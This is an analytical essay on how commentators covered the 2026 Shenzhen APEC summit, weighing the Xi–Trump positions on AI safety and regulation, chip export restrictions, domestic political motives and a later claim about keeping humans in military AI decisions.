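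The presidents are also closer than the headlines suggest on whether to restrain AI development. In September the heads of several American AI companies renewed their calls to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that developers coordinate the slowdown. Channing Lee describes the response in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

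Xi and Trump met in Washington that same month, and neither side agreed to slow anything down. Lee was writing before the Shenzhen summit, but the episode casts doubt on the claim that one president wants restraint and the other wants speed. Both governments rejected the most demanding safety proposal available, each apparently suspecting that it would help the other. They then agreed to set up a dialogue and a way to report incidents. They disagree mainly about who should write the rules, and much less about whether to restrain the strongest models.

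AFP's explanation of Trump's position is a reason not to understate his differences with Xi. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Trump has repeatedly rejected wide-reaching international governance because it could hold the United States back in its race with China. If that is his main reason, it also applies to some bilateral agreements, since a deal with Beijing could delay an American developer's model as much as a UN rule could. It would not apply to a simple exchange of warnings.

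### Chips as the real dispute

Some commentators, including Michelle Ng of Singapore's *Straits Times*, saw the disagreement over AI as one about hardware rather than regulation. Her article from the night of the 19th, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), describes a warm meeting of about an hour, at which Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. She contrasts this warmth with the new American limits on AI chips and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

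Ng reports that Trump's opening remarks covered oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme, trade and American farmers. He did not continue his morning attack on regulation there. This is weak evidence against a direct clash, though the presidents may have argued about AI after the cameras left.

CNA's analysis *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the next day, also starts with chips. The analysts it cites say that the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal, and political change in Washington could test the limits of a "fragile" détente. They do not list a dispute over global AI rules. On the day of Trump's speech, both Business Standard and Castillo and Kurtenbach had also discussed it alongside the chip restrictions.

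These writers have good evidence for their choice, since the chip rule was binding and nothing as concrete was at stake in AI governance. But a dispute about who may buy or rent chips is weak evidence of what either president thinks about AI safety.

The Nvidia scandal probably mattered less in the meeting than in the coverage of it. Castillo and Kurtenbach tie the chip dispute to Huang's relationship with a Chinese technology executive, and Ng also mentions the affair. But according to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi did not discuss the spying allegations. Bessent had an obvious interest in playing the scandal down, though the subject would also have been awkward for both leaders.

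The text that all 21 leaders adopted includes a phrase about the "voluntary exchange of good practices". In their live blog, which the site ChinaTechNews reposted as *APEC live* (2026), Nikkei Asia's reporters read this as a nod to the AI rivalry between the United States and China. That seems a stretch, because APEC's texts are full of voluntary exchanges on all sorts of subjects.

Commentators had little time to study the text. The entry is from 18:45, and by 19:58 its page on the official APEC website showed only an error. Xinhua published the Chinese version at 21:18 and the English version later. The APEC secretariat did not answer Nikkei's request for comment.

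The same reporters handled the Xi–Trump meeting more carefully. Their 16:21 entry lists the request on AI along with Taiwan, the planned action plan and the trade truce, and attributes all of this to the Chinese government's account. They do not connect the request with Trump's speech that morning. A live blog can report events separately without joining them into one story, and here that format gave readers a more accurate impression than the polished articles that came later.

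Delegates from smaller members had their own interests in AI, which did not fully match either president's position. Taiwan's representative, Acer founder Stan Shih, told reporters in Taipei that at the summit he had called the island an "indispensable partner in the progress of global AI", according to *APEC live*. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Shih was mainly concerned with who takes part in producing the technology. In the remarks Nikkei quotes, he takes no position on who should regulate it.

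### Motives at home and abroad

Other writers tried to explain each president's behaviour in Shenzhen. They mostly addressed the summit as a whole rather than the statements on AI, so their arguments need some adjustment to explain why Xi asked for coordination or why Trump attacked regulation.

Ng thinks the meeting gave Xi a chance to show that Beijing could keep up its relations with Washington while hosting a major regional gathering. She adds that China used its role as host to promote free trade, in contrast with what it often calls rising protectionism. The American commentator Danny Haiphong published *Observations at a historic APEC* (2026) in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. He argues that Xi greeted Trump at the airport to show the world that China treats its partners as equals, including those it is in conflict with. Haiphong thinks Trump misunderstood the greeting when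 he told Fox News it was "a big win for us".

A wish for international standing explains Xi's speech in Shanghai, where he had a large foreign audience, much better than it explains his call for AI safety. The call could have helped him look like a responsible leader, but he made it in a private meeting, after leaving the subject out of his speech to the region's leaders.

Xi may also have hoped for relief from the chip restrictions. Haiphong calls American export restrictions, tariffs and sanctions on China's technology sector "counterproductive" and blames them for disrupting supply chains, but he does not suggest that Xi offered cooperation on safety in exchange for relief. Such an offer would make some sense, because the United States would find it harder to justify restrictions against a country it was working with on AI's dangers. But neither Xi's sentence on AI nor Beijing's published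 complaints about the chip rule linked the two subjects, so this remains a guess about his motives.

More broadly, Haiphong contrasts a China that builds partnerships with a United States that has "taken a different path". For China, he cites trade figures, including a 23.9 percent rise over a year in its trade with other APEC economies. For the United States, he cites its tariffs and a 44 percent jump in its trade deficit with South-East Asian countries. His figures may well be right, but he leaves out China's own restrictions, such as its draft export controls on AI. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, criticised "arbitrary" export curbs during her short visit to Shenzhen, according to *APEC live*, in an apparent reference to China's.

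Haiphong also says that Trump came to the three-way talks with Xi and Putin under "immense" pressure at home. The war with Iran had raised American living costs by $265 billion, or about $2,000 for an average household, and Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections. George Chen, a partner at the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that a deal on farm goods could help Trump politically, particularly in agricultural states.

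The same pressure could help explain Trump's speech on AI. Part of it sounds as if he meant it for voters. iNews24 reports that he told the leaders American inflation had been below 2 percent for three months, which would interest American voters more than his audience at the summit. "Globalist" is also a term from American politics, and many of his supporters like to hear him use it.

Trump would probably have opposed international AI rules whatever the midterm results, since his officials had rejected global governance of AI more than a year before the election. Opposing such rules was also not an obvious way to win voters back, because Americans who worried about AI might have preferred more regulation. The audience at home may explain his choice of words, though.

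### Commentary before and after Bessent's interview

Most of these articles appeared before Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The news reports and Ng's article date from the 19th or the early hours of the 20th, Shenzhen time, and CNA published its analysis at 12:30 a.m. on the 20th, Washington time. These writers could not have taken Bessent's claim into account, and two of their judgements look different in light of it.

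AFP had listed dangers that worry both countries, such as attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons made with AI's help, and AI agents that get out of control. It listed military use and mass surveillance separately, as potential flashpoints between the two powers. A day later, Bessent presented military use as the subject on which the presidents agreed. If he was right, their first shared principle concerned one of the hardest topics on AFP's list. Military AI could still remain a flashpoint, because the details are unsettled.

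Chen had told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than contentious issues such as AI and chip controls. He suggested that both sides might start with something easy, show results and build "more mutual trust". Bessent instead announced an understanding on AI, while on trade he reported a "robust discussion" and gave no specifics, according to AsiaOne. Officials had warned before the trip that it would not produce announcements on tariff cuts.

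Two presidents can say that humans should stay involved in war without buying, changing or revealing anything, which may be why they managed it in an hour. In that sense, a broad statement about AI was the easy subject. Chen's advice still makes sense for what would have to follow, such as definitions, inspections or limits on particular weapons, because those would require more of both countries.

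The most hopeful view, that the Shenzhen talks created a real opening for AI safety, comes mainly from American officials, who wanted the trip to look successful. Chen and the analysts cited by CNA had less reason to praise the result and were more cautious. But their caution was about relations between the two countries in general, and a fragile relationship can also be a reason to set up an emergency hotline.

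Discussion after the interview treated AI safety as a matter between Washington and Beijing. On 23 November the National Committee on United States-China Relations, an American non-profit, recorded a conversation with the China specialists Kyle Chan and Henrietta Levin, which it published as *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). The full title includes "U.S.-China AI Safety and Trade". This framing is closer to what Xi had asked for than the headlines about global regulation were, though a title is weak evidence of what specialists thought.

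No writer who published before the interview seems to have said that it changed their mind. Most were reporting one day's news and had little reason to return to it. Haiphong, writing ten days after Bessent spoke, still described the United States as the less cooperative of the two powers. He bases his case on tariffs, sanctions and export restrictions, which an understanding about military AI would not remove.
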